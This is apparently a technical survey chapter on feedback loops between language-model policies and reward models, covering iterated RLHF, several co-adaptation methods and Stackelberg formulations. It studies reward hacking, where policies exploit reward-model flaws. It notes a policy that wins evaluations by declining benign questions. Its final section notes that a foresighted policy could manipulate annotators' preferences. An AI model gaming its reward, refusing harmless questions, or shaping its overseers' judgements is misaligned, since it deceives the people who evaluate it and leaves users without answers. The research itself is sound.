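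Local stability needs no assumption about the environment. Mandal's algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its estimated value, weighted by how often the policy visits the state. Apart from that weighting, this update is the KL-regularised step with the previous policy as the reference. The mixture of the policies from all $R$ rounds is locally stable up to an error of order $1/\sqrt{R}$, even if the environment responds discontinuously.

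Global stability can fail for every mixture. Mandal's example is a chain of $H$ stages with a reward only at the end. At each stage, one of two actions is safe and the other ends the run with probability $2\varepsilon$. The same action is safe at every stage, and the environment sets which one, always to the disadvantage of the deployed policy. Under a mixture that hovers around equal chances, each action is safe about half the time. Changing the choice at one stage then gains as much in one environment as it loses in the other, so the mixture is locally stable. It is not globally stable, because changing the choice at all stages together can improve the average chance of survival. With ten stages and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, random choices survive with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. Always choosing the first action survives for certain in one environment and with probability $0.8^{10}$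 in the other, about 0.55 on average. With a single stage, local and global stability coincide.

To recover a global guarantee, Mandal assumes that every induced transition function stays within $\varepsilon_P$ of some common reference. The transition function may change arbitrarily within that range, and the reward may depend on the policy in any way. A similar algorithm, without the weighting by visits, then reaches global stability up to an error of $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, this error is 9, while the largest possible value of any policy is 10, so the guarantee is almost empty. For learners that see only a limited number of sampled trajectories, Mandal's lower bound at the same settings is 0.011. The smallest achievable error could lie anywhere between these two bounds.

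The most useful case for a preference loop is $\varepsilon_P = 0$, where the policy changes its evaluator but not what happens after each action. The remaining error is then zero, and a mixture of policies can be globally stable in tasks of any length, no matter how abruptly the evaluator responds.

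## Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

Whether a loop contracts depends on $\kappa$, the strength of the evaluator's response to a change in the policy. When the evaluator is a reward model, $\kappa$ depends on how developers refit it. The standard procedure is iterated RLHF, in which each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. Annotators mark the response they prefer.
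3. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, and perhaps on those from earlier rounds.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy against the new reward model.

The next round starts with samples from the resulting policy.

The process is repeated because a reward model trained once is trained only on the starting policy's responses. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the comparisons, and the reward model's errors on them grow. The policy then learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, so the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. This is called *overoptimisation*. New comparisons let annotators correct the scores of the policy's current responses.

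### Why the refitted reward changes

In the ideal case from the first section, every refit returns the same reward because the reward model can match the annotators' preferences exactly, the policy gives every response a nonzero probability, and the comparisons are unlimited. If the annotators' preferences stay the same, the fit can therefore depend on the policy only when the reward model has too little capacity, the policy never produces some responses, or the data are finite.

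To see the effect of a reward model's limited capacity, suppose that annotators judge answers only by length and like medium ones best. Short, medium and long answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, so annotators prefer a medium answer in 73 per cent of its comparisons with either of the others. The reward model can only fit a straight line, so its score changes by the same amount from short to medium as from medium to long. If the policy gives mostly short and medium answers, the fitted line slopes upwards. Long answers then get the highest score, though annotators like them no better than short ones.

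Suppose the reference policy gives short, medium and long answers equal probability, and the policy starts with 50 per cent short, 45 per cent medium and 5 per cent long answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, 99.6 per cent of the policy's answers are long after the first round. Medium answers beat long ones in the new comparisons, so the next fitted line slopes downwards, and more than 99.9 per cent of the policy's answers become short. The policy then alternates between long and short answers and almost never gives the medium answers that annotators like best. With $\beta$ above about 0.31, the loop converges to equal thirds, where the fitted line is flat and the policy matches its reference.

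A reward model with a separate score for each length has enough capacity to recover the rewards 0, 1 and 0 from any policy that produces all three lengths, given enough comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then gives the medium answer 99.99 per cent of the time after a single round. But this policy produces almost no data about length for the next refit. A batch of 1,000 pairs has only about a one in six chance of containing even one comparison between answers of different lengths. A reward model trained from scratch on that batch alone would usually learn nothing about length, and the policy trained on that reward model could lose its earlier gains.

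Language models usually have all three problems. The space of possible texts is far too large for any policy to cover, and the reward model has to generalise from a few thousand comparisons and may be too small to represent the annotators' judgements. No set of scores can represent cyclic preferences, like those of the three annotators in the first section, so they are an extreme case of limited capacity.

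### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this loop. They replaced the human annotators with a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, so that they could measure true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the gold model's labels had 70 million or 160 million. Because the gold model never changes, shifts in the learned reward between rounds cannot come from changes in its preferences. The learned reward models are also probably too small to represent the gold model's judgements exactly.

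In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset and simulator for research on preference training. Wolf and colleagues trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, always starting from the same base network. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each step can change the policy. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy with the gold model on 2,000 instructions not used in training. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

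Overoptimisation was severe in the first round. Once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats, its gold score collapsed to below zero. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept positive scores at that distance. The gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

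Average scores do not capture all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round. The reward model was most accurate near the policy that had supplied its data, but optimisation still moved the next policy out of that region.

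#### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds, and on all comparisons collected so far. Training on all of them gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest data alone.

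This suggests that the amount of data mattered more than its age. By the fourth round, the best method had four times as many comparisons as the other two, while mixing old and new comparisons without increasing the total helped little. But none of the three methods gives the reward model 4,000 comparisons from the original policy alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from sampling the newer policies, which is the reason for iterating.

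Keeping old data also makes the reward model respond less to the latest policy, because in round $k$ the newest comparisons are only $1/k$ of the total. In the straight-line example, this would damp the swings between short and long answers. But training the reward model takes more compute with each round.

#### Combining reward models

An alternative is to keep the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues combined all reward models so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights into a single network. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights did no better overall than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, all methods improved. The two methods that combine scores improved the most, and by the fourth round both came close to pooling the data. This fits the argument above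 about capacity, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

#### Where the policy restarts

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each round: the original fine-tuned model, the previous round's policy, and an interpolation between the previous round's starting and final weights. The choice had a large effect, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable.

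Runs that continued from the previous round's policy did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With comparisons sampled the same way, policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round. A better reward model was therefore not enough to repair a policy that had already overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training, which leaves the policy's samples so similar that later rounds have hardly anything to select from. Each round also begins further from the original model, so the distance accumulates.

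Interpolation improved the average from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. Restarting the policy each round avoids these problems because an earlier round can affect the next policy only through the reward model. But it also discards the previous round's progress, which limits how far the policy can improve.

### How far a small change in reward can move the policy

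In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply the theory of performative prediction to this loop, treating the reward model as the deployed model. The policy trained against a reward model $\phi$ produces the responses $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the next refit. They argue that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimised, since it would still be the best fit to the responses of the policy trained against it.

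In the straight-line example, the flat line at equal thirds is performatively stable and the policy doesn't overoptimise it, but the line contains no information about which answers are better.

The convergence theorem needs a bound on sensitivity, here meaning how far the responses shift per unit of change in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues argue that this condition generally fails, because PPO searches for the best policy under the reward, and a small change in the reward can greatly change which policy is best. They conclude that the theorem does not guarantee convergence at a linear rate.

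The bound from the previous section, $d/(2\beta)$ for a change of at most $d$ in the rewards, quantifies this argument. It is finite for any positive $\beta$, but Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$, which makes the factor $1/(2\beta)$ equal to 5,000. If two responses start with equal probability and equal reward, increasing the reward of one by 0.001 raises its probability from 50 to 99.995 per cent. An annotator comparing two responses with that reward gap would choose almost at random.

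The contraction condition requires $\kappa$ to be below 0.0002, so even two policies with no responses in common would have to lead to reward models that differ by less than 0.0002 on every response. Two reward models, each trained on 1,000 noisy comparisons, are unlikely to agree that closely, even if both are trained on samples from the same policy.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the loop may converge without meeting it. The bound also applies to the exact solution, and 6,000 steps of PPO at a low learning rate probably end far from that solution. In this experiment, the limited training restricted the policy's movement more than the penalty did, since a divergence of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02. The gap narrowed over four rounds, which is consistent with convergence, but four rounds are too few to rule out a slow drift or a long cycle.

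### Keeping the evaluator current without new annotation

Human labels in every round are expensive, and several newer designs adapt the evaluator to the policy in other ways. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* derives labels from the policy's own progress. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) train a video generator while continually refitting its reward model on new samples and a fixed set of preferences between real videos. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one network as both policy and evaluator. Dynalize, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leaves the reward model fixed and subtracts penalties for flaws that appear during training.

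| Design | What changes the evaluator | Outside information during training | Length of the test | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught | pairs of new and old responses, with the new one marked as better | none beyond the prompts | four policy updates | proof sketch with strong assumptions |
| CORE | current samples, marked as worse than preferred real videos | preference pairs of real videos | 600 steps | no proof; stable at the last checkpoint |
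| URPO | every update to the weights it shares with the policy | human preference data and checkable answers | one training run per setting | no proof |
| Dynalize | penalties written by a second language model | that model's view of what counts as a flaw | 200 steps | no proof; the list of penalties tends to grow |

### Marking the newest output as better or worse

Mutual-Taught and CORE both label the policy's latest output automatically, but in opposite ways.

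In Mutual-Taught, the current reward model ranks several responses to each prompt, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs of better and worse responses. This should improve the policy, so the method labels the new policy's response to each prompt as better than the old policy's and refits the reward model to these pairs. It drops a pair if the previous reward model scored the old response higher by a clear margin. Each refit starts from the original reward model and also includes pairs that the original model labelled, which helps preserve what it learned from human preferences.

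The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with GPT-4 as judge. On AlpacaEval-2, a set of 805 instructions, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 23.1 to 38.4 per cent after the first policy update. It reached 54.1 per cent after the reward model was refit and the policy updated again. Three policy updates against the unchanged reward model reached only 47.2 per cent, even though that run also trained the policy on the prompts reserved for refitting. This is good evidence that the refit helped.

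The reward model improved from 84.7 to 87.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The gain came entirely from the reasoning category, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7. Small changes in the two chat categories cancelled out, and the safety score did not change. The policy's gains were also uneven, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.2 to 70.7 per cent.

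The method's weakness is that its labels assume the policy has improved, which is what they are meant to measure. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, its new responses contain the exploit, and the refit treats them as better. The filter cannot catch this because it relies on the same reward model. In iterated RLHF, by contrast, an annotator can still prefer the old response.

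A longer run shows how the reward model's preferences can diverge from true quality. Over the first three policy updates, the AlpacaEval-2 score rose from 34.7 to 41.0 and then to 44.9. After the fourth, it fell to 40.3, yet the reward model in use still preferred the new policy's responses to the old policy's 57.7 per cent of the time. The method stops when this figure is below 60 per cent, so it would have rejected the fourth update. But the rule only detects small gains, so a policy that had found an easy way to exploit the reward model might beat its predecessor by a wide margin and pass.

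The convergence argument assumes exact optimisation in both steps and labels that are right on average, which excludes the case of an exploited reward model. Its objective, the expected reward of an ideal policy, can also rise without either model improving. According to the proof sketch, this expected reward never falls from one round to the next. However, adding a constant to every score raises it without changing any preference, and the loss used to refit the reward model does not depend on such constants.

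In CORE, the generated sample always loses. Su and colleagues train a reward model that scores videos in the generator's compressed internal representation, before the generator turns them into pixels. If $\hat y$ is a generated video, $y^+$ a preferred real video and $y^-$ a less preferred one, the reward model minimises the average of

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,r(\hat y)-r(y^+)}\big) + \tfrac12 \log\!\big(1+e^{\,r(y^-)-r(y^+)}\big).$$

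The reward model's loss has two Bradley–Terry terms. The first trains the model to score the preferred real video above the generated one. With this term alone, the model could learn to detect harmless traces of generation instead of poor quality. The second term also trains it to rank real videos by quality, so looking real is not enough for a high score.

The reward model gets ten updates for each update to the generator, far more than in iterated RLHF. Su and colleagues argue that this is necessary here because the generator can leave the region covered by the reward model's data within a few hundred updates. With a fixed reward model, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of test videos with substantial motion fell from 68 to 28 per cent.

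Frequent refitting didn't solve the problem on its own. In a run that aimed for a fixed score of 0.9, the share of moving videos fell from 90 per cent at step 300 to 78 per cent at step 400 and 19 per cent at step 750. The reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target and the reward kept pushing it at every step. Some quality measures improved during the collapse because videos that barely move score very well on frame-to-frame consistency.

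CORE replaces this fixed target with the score of a real video made for the same prompt. The reward term has no further effect once the generated video scores as high as the real one, so the loop can settle. This happened in 44 per cent of the generator's updates. In runs of 100 steps from the same starting point, the share of moving videos fell to 57 per cent with the fixed target and stayed at 69 per cent with CORE's target. Two other terms in the generator's loss also keep it close to real videos. The first is its original training objective, which the fixed-target runs also had. The second pulls the features of a generated video towards those of the matching real one.

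At step 600, between 82 and 87 per cent of the full method's videos showed motion, depending on the results table and the strength of the second anchor. The overall score on VBench, a standard test of video quality, rose from 83.96 to 84.92, although the quality of individual frames fell. Su and colleagues give no results for CORE after step 600, but the worst figure for the fixed-target run at the same learning rate comes from step 750. This weakens the evidence that CORE avoids a late collapse, and the 100-step runs are the fairer test.

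Because CORE and Mutual-Taught use opposite labels, they also have different limits. CORE ties the generator to real videos, so the generator cannot learn from the reward to produce better videos than the ones it imitates. Mutual-Taught does not have this limit, but nothing outside its loop can show that the latest change was a mistake.

### One network as policy and evaluator

URPO has no separate refitting step because the evaluator and the policy share all their weights. Lu and colleagues train the shared network on three kinds of task at once: mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, sets of responses with known human or AI rankings, and open-ended instructions.

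For a ranked set, the network scores each of the $N$ responses. Its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. With three responses and one pair in the wrong order, $\tau$ is one third. For an open-ended instruction, the network writes eight responses, scores them itself, and uses the scores as rewards. Each update makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps, so that the network learns to judge responses before its own scores are used as rewards.

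The preference data are necessary, since without them the network scored 62.4 on RewardBench, not far above the untrained base model's 57.2. With preference data and self-scored instructions but no reasoning problems, it reached 84.7, compared with 83.6 for a separate reward model trained on preference data alone. The headline figure of 85.2 comes from training on preference data and reasoning problems without self-scored instructions. It therefore shows that practice in reasoning can improve an evaluator, but not that judging its own responses can.

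Policies trained with URPO did somewhat better than policies trained against the separate reward model. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, they scored 44.8 instead of 42.2 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 instead of 32.7 on six mathematics tests. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they scored higher on AlpacaEval but slightly lower on the mathematics average. Training collapsed on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, and Lu and colleagues switched to a version with additional training on reasoning data.

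The human rankings in URPO come from existing public datasets, so they don't change as the policy does. If the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the datasets, there are no new labels to check whether the network still judges such responses correctly. Lu and colleagues also set the KL coefficient to zero, so the condition $\kappa < 2\beta$ fails for every evaluator that responds to the policy at all. Only the small learning rate and the limits on update size restrain the loop.

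### Adding penalties to a fixed reward model

Baldo and colleagues observe training from outside the loop. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their reward scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller model checks every response against that list. The reward at step $t$ is

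$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the fixed reward model, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows flaw $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on two tasks without checkable answers: writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell.

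| Task and benchmark scale | Training signal | Best checkpoint | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling (1 to 6) | with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The model that wrote the penalties also judged these benchmarks, so its scores could favour responses without the flaws it had listed. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations, and the late advantage was at least as large with both.

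The policy often exploited the reward model in trivial ways. Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". One such reply is harmless, but a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot penalise the repetition. Longer context did not remove the problem. When Baldo and colleagues trained on conversations with up to four of the policy's own replies, so that the reward model had the earlier ones as context, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

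A new penalty immediately lowers the reward of every response that triggers it by 0.5, however little the policy has changed, so this evaluator's update map is not smooth and no finite $\kappa$ applies. The rule for removing penalties can also produce a cycle in which a flaw disappears, its penalty is removed, and the flaw then raises the reward again. This seems to have happened at least once in the story task, where a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45. In the counselling task, the policy kept the most common flaws at a low rate, so their penalties stayed while new ones were added. The last of the 20 penalties entered at step 187, so the evaluator had not settled even though the policy's benchmark scores had stopped falling.

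Baldo and colleagues also used their findings to retrain the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred response triggered no penalty and scored highly under the original reward model, while the other response triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new policy against the new reward model. As before, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, but most of the exploits were new.

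The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.5 per cent before retraining and 78.6 per cent after, so this measure had not revealed the flaws. The new pairs contained no new human judgements, since their labels came from the list of known flaws and the old reward model. Retraining this way can remove the exploits on the list, but it adds no information about responses that no policy has yet produced. Collecting new human labels in every round, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, can correct any error that appears in the policy's samples, but only after the policy has begun to exploit it.

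## Policies that anticipate how the reward model will change

In the loops described so far, each policy step trains against the current reward model as if it were fixed, although the policy's responses will change the model's scores at the next refit. Gauthier and colleagues call a policy step that ignores this effect *myopic*. They argue that myopic steps lead policies to exploit their reward models, and that *foresighted* steps, which account for the effect, would correct the reward models' errors. Their argument holds under some conditions, but it relies on labels that the policy cannot change.

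### The policy leads and the reward model follows

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the leader) commits to a choice and the other (the follower) then responds. The leader can therefore take the response into account when choosing. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy, with weights $\theta$, as the leader and the reward model, with weights $\phi$, as the follower. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's expected reward minus the KL penalty, and let $Q(\theta,\phi)$ be the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses. The leader's problem is

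$$\max_\theta F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi Q(\theta,\phi).$$

Myopic training improves $J$ while holding $\phi$ fixed, then refits $\phi$ and repeats. If this process converges, the resulting policy is performatively stable, whereas a policy that maximizes $F$ is performatively optimal.

To find the gradient of $F$, start from the refitted reward model. Its loss is at a minimum, so $\nabla_\phi Q(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ shows how the reward model's weights respond to the policy's:

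$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} Q, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} Q.$$

The chain rule then gives the total gradient,

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J .$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the *steering* term, which myopic training omits. It is the effect of the policy on the reward model's weights multiplied by the effect of those weights on the policy's average score.

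The steering term is easier to interpret with *influence functions*, which statisticians use to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model. Suppose the refit gave slightly more weight to response $y$ to prompt $x$. If $\ell$ is the loss on that response, the reward model's weights would move at the rate

$$I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

The gradient of $\ell$ is the pull of this one response, and $H^{-1}$ accounts for the resistance of the rest of the data. Making a response more likely under the policy has the same effect as giving it more weight in the refit. Gauthier and colleagues use this to show that the total gradient is an ordinary policy gradient for a different reward, the *effective reward*

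$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + v^{\top} I(x,y), \qquad v = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi r_{\phi^*}(x,y)\big].$$

The added part is positive if training the reward model on this response would raise the policy's average score.

### When foresight corrects the reward model's errors

Gauthier and colleagues call foresight self-correcting, because the added part lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. This seems to conflict with their observation that the added part also gives a response a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overrating it.

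A simple case shows when the first description is right. Suppose that annotators give each response a fixed score $U(x,y)$, that the reward model minimises its squared error on unlimited responses from the current policy, and that it can freely add a constant to all its scores. At the best fit its errors average to zero, since otherwise a different constant would reduce the loss. The average fitted score therefore equals the average true score, and

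$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[U(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Foresighted training maximises true quality minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model is too simple to represent $U$. If the reward model is linear in fixed features, the effective reward of every response is exactly $U(x,y)$, so the bonus correctly goes to responses whose true score is higher than their fitted score.

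In the previous section's example, short, medium and long answers had true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the reward model could fit only a straight line. If annotators report these rewards as scores, a foresighted policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the medium answer 99.99 per cent of the time.

The same guarantee does not hold for comparisons. In the pairwise version of the theory, annotators compare one response from the policy with one from the reference policy. Only differences in reward matter, so the average fitted score need not match the average true reward. The fitted line slopes downwards if the policy gives more long answers than short ones, and upwards if it gives more short ones. No policy can therefore average a higher score than the reference policy, and the foresighted optimum is the reference policy, which gives short, medium and long answers equally often. Foresight stops the policy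 from swinging between long and short answers, but the policy learns nothing about medium ones.

With comparisons, the bonus can also go to the wrong response. Suppose annotators prefer response A to a fixed reference response 90 per cent of the time and response B 85 per cent of the time. The reward model multiplies a single learned weight by a feature that equals 0 for the reference response, 1 for A and 10 for B. Every refit gives a positive weight, so myopic training always chooses B. With a negligible KL penalty, the foresighted optimum gives A about 97 per cent of the time and B about 3 per cent. That is much better than the myopic result, but the best policy never gives B. Including B raises the average fitted score from 2.20 to 2.24 but lowers the average true reward from 2.20 to 2.18. The fitted score can rise because the Bradley–Terry loss lowers an overrated response's score only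 in proportion to the error in its predicted win rate, which for B is at most 15 percentage points, however high its score.

### Alignment collapse in simulation

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for a loop in which a myopic policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. Accurate labels for overrated responses should correct their scores, so it is not obvious why retraining would reinforce the errors. In an appendix, they give a more plausible account, in which retraining corrects the error, but by then the policy has moved to other responses that the reward model overrates.

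In the simplest case they analyse, errors persist because the policy never explores. The policy outputs a vector $y$, the reward model scores it as $w^\top y$, and true quality peaks at one particular vector. If each policy step finds the exact optimum, its output is a multiple of $w$. The next refit then has data only along $w$, so it can change the length of $w$ but not its direction. The policy therefore stays on the line set by the reward model's initial weights. Under the conditions of their proof, it settles beyond the best point on that line.

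To include the missing term in practice, Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds a multiple of the steering correction to the policy's objective. Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for large networks, so they replace $H$ with the identity matrix and $v$ with the response's own gradient. With squared error, the correction becomes

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2 .$$

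The approximation always has the self-correcting sign, even for responses where the exact steering term would have the opposite sign, so it assumes the property that the theory was supposed to explain. It also requires the true score $U$, which developers do not have. A second version, called lookahead, replaces the correction with the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the score has just fallen, the method treats the response as overrated.

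The first version was tested in a 10-dimensional simulation, where true quality was a narrow peak of height 10. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO ended close to it. The result held across five random seeds.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of foresight, because the FPO correction contains $U$. Its gradient leads the policy directly towards higher true quality, while standard training has no access to $U$. A fairer baseline would also train the policy with $U$, but without the steering formula.

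The ablations are more informative about the cause of collapse. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated it under standard training. Increasing the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every sample since the start let standard training approach the peak. Both results agree with Wolf and colleagues' findings and suggest that using a larger reward model and keeping old data can avoid much of the problem without foresight.

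### The test on a language model

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and ran for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy generated eight short responses, and the method chose one for the policy to imitate. Standard training chose the response with the highest reward, while FPO chose the one with the highest sum of reward and correction. The reward model then trained on a comparison between the chosen response and a reference response. A frozen copy of the original Llama model supplied the "true" preferences in place of human annotators.

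Gauthier and colleagues then had another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compare the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
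| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The result for lookahead matters most in practice, because lookahead doesn't need the true preferences to choose responses, but the result is weak. Its p-value is 0.029 one-sided, or 0.057 two-sided. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the win rate to 52.5 per cent. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the p-value reflects variation between prompts but not between runs.

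The larger effect may have other explanations. The "true" preference was based on the probability that the frozen Llama model assigned to a response, so it favored text that the starting model would be likely to write. FPO with access to this preference may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The comparisons do not include the starting model, so they cannot show whether any of the three training methods improved it.

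Some of the wins may also come from declining to answer. In four of the ten example questions that Gauthier and colleagues print, the policy trained with true preferences said it could not provide the information. One of these questions only asked for the name of the United Arab Emirates. The judge's instructions penalised confident false statements, so an uninformative answer could beat a wrong one. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were about 49 per cent for all three policies.

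The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the theory applies to ordinary reward models, which violate its assumption of strong convexity. In the 10-dimensional simulation, Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of negative curvature at every one. The correction computed with $H^{-1}$ still pointed in nearly the same direction as the simpler version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But without strong convexity, the formula with $H^{-1}$ may not describe how the reward model responds, so this agreement doesn't validate either version.

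In the Llama experiment, only the final layer of the reward model was trainable, so the Bradley–Terry loss was convex in the trainable weights. This avoids the difficulty that a full reward model would raise. The theory requires the reward model to converge between policy steps, but the experiment alternated single updates to the policy and the reward model, about 125 each, so the reward model had no chance to converge.

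### Other leaders and other opponents

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order of the game. The reward model leads, and the policy follows by training to the optimum for that reward. Chakraborty and colleagues look for a reward that correctly predicts human choices between the resulting policy's behaviours. Changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the comparisons used to measure the reward's accuracy. The gradient therefore includes the derivative of the optimal policy with respect to the reward, which they obtain by the same implicit differentiation. They assume that each reward has a unique optimal policy, just as Gauthier and colleagues assume that each policy has a unique best reward model.

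They tested the method on simulated robots and reported that it needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples to learn a task.

The reversed game has its own incentive problem. In preference learning, the leader is the reward model, and its objective is the likelihood of the human choices, averaged over the comparisons that the policy generates. If two behaviours are equally good, the expected log loss is at least 0.69 even with a perfect reward, because people choose each one half the time. If people prefer one behaviour 95 per cent of the time, the minimum is 0.20. A reward model can therefore improve its objective by producing a policy that mixes good behaviour with bad, because the comparisons become easier to predict. The forecaster of the biased coin in *Performative Prediction* reduced its loss in the same way, by making the coin more predictable.

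Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, keep the policy as leader but replace the reward model with an adversary that alters the preference data. Their method, SGPO, trains the policy to fit the data as well as possible after the adversary has made the most damaging change it can within an earth mover's distance of $\epsilon$. Under their assumptions, if the true preferences lie within $\epsilon$ of the recorded ones, the policy's regret is at most a constant times $\epsilon$.

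Anticipating the adversary makes the policy less sensitive to wrong labels, whatever their cause. This purpose differs from that of anticipating changes in a reward model, because the adversary does not learn from the policy's responses and has no errors for the policy to exploit or correct.

The practical version started from 2,000 human preferences, about one thirtieth of the UltraFeedback dataset. In each of three rounds, the policy ranked its own responses to new prompts, the adversary reweighted the resulting pairs, and the policy trained on them. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, the final policy won 40.1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 as judged by GPT-4, or 33.3 per cent after adjusting for response length.

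The robustness guarantee applies only when human preferences are within $\epsilon$ of the training data, because the adversary can move the data no further than that. After the first round, most of the data come from the policy's own rankings, which may share a bias that puts them further than $\epsilon$ from human preferences. The convergence proof has a similar gap. It centres each round's permitted changes on the adversary's previous choice, so the data can drift by up to $\epsilon$ in every round, whereas the regret bound allows a total of $\epsilon$ from the original data.

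### When the policy can change the judges

In SGPO the preferences move against the policy. A policy that talks to people may instead move their preferences in its favour. The case with squared error shows what foresight does then. Let $U_\pi(x,y)$ be the score that annotators give once they have been exposed to policy $\pi$. The reward model's errors still average to zero at the best fit, so foresighted training now maximises

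$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[U_\pi(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The policy can increase this by giving better responses or by making the annotators easier to please. With a fixed $U$, only the first is possible.

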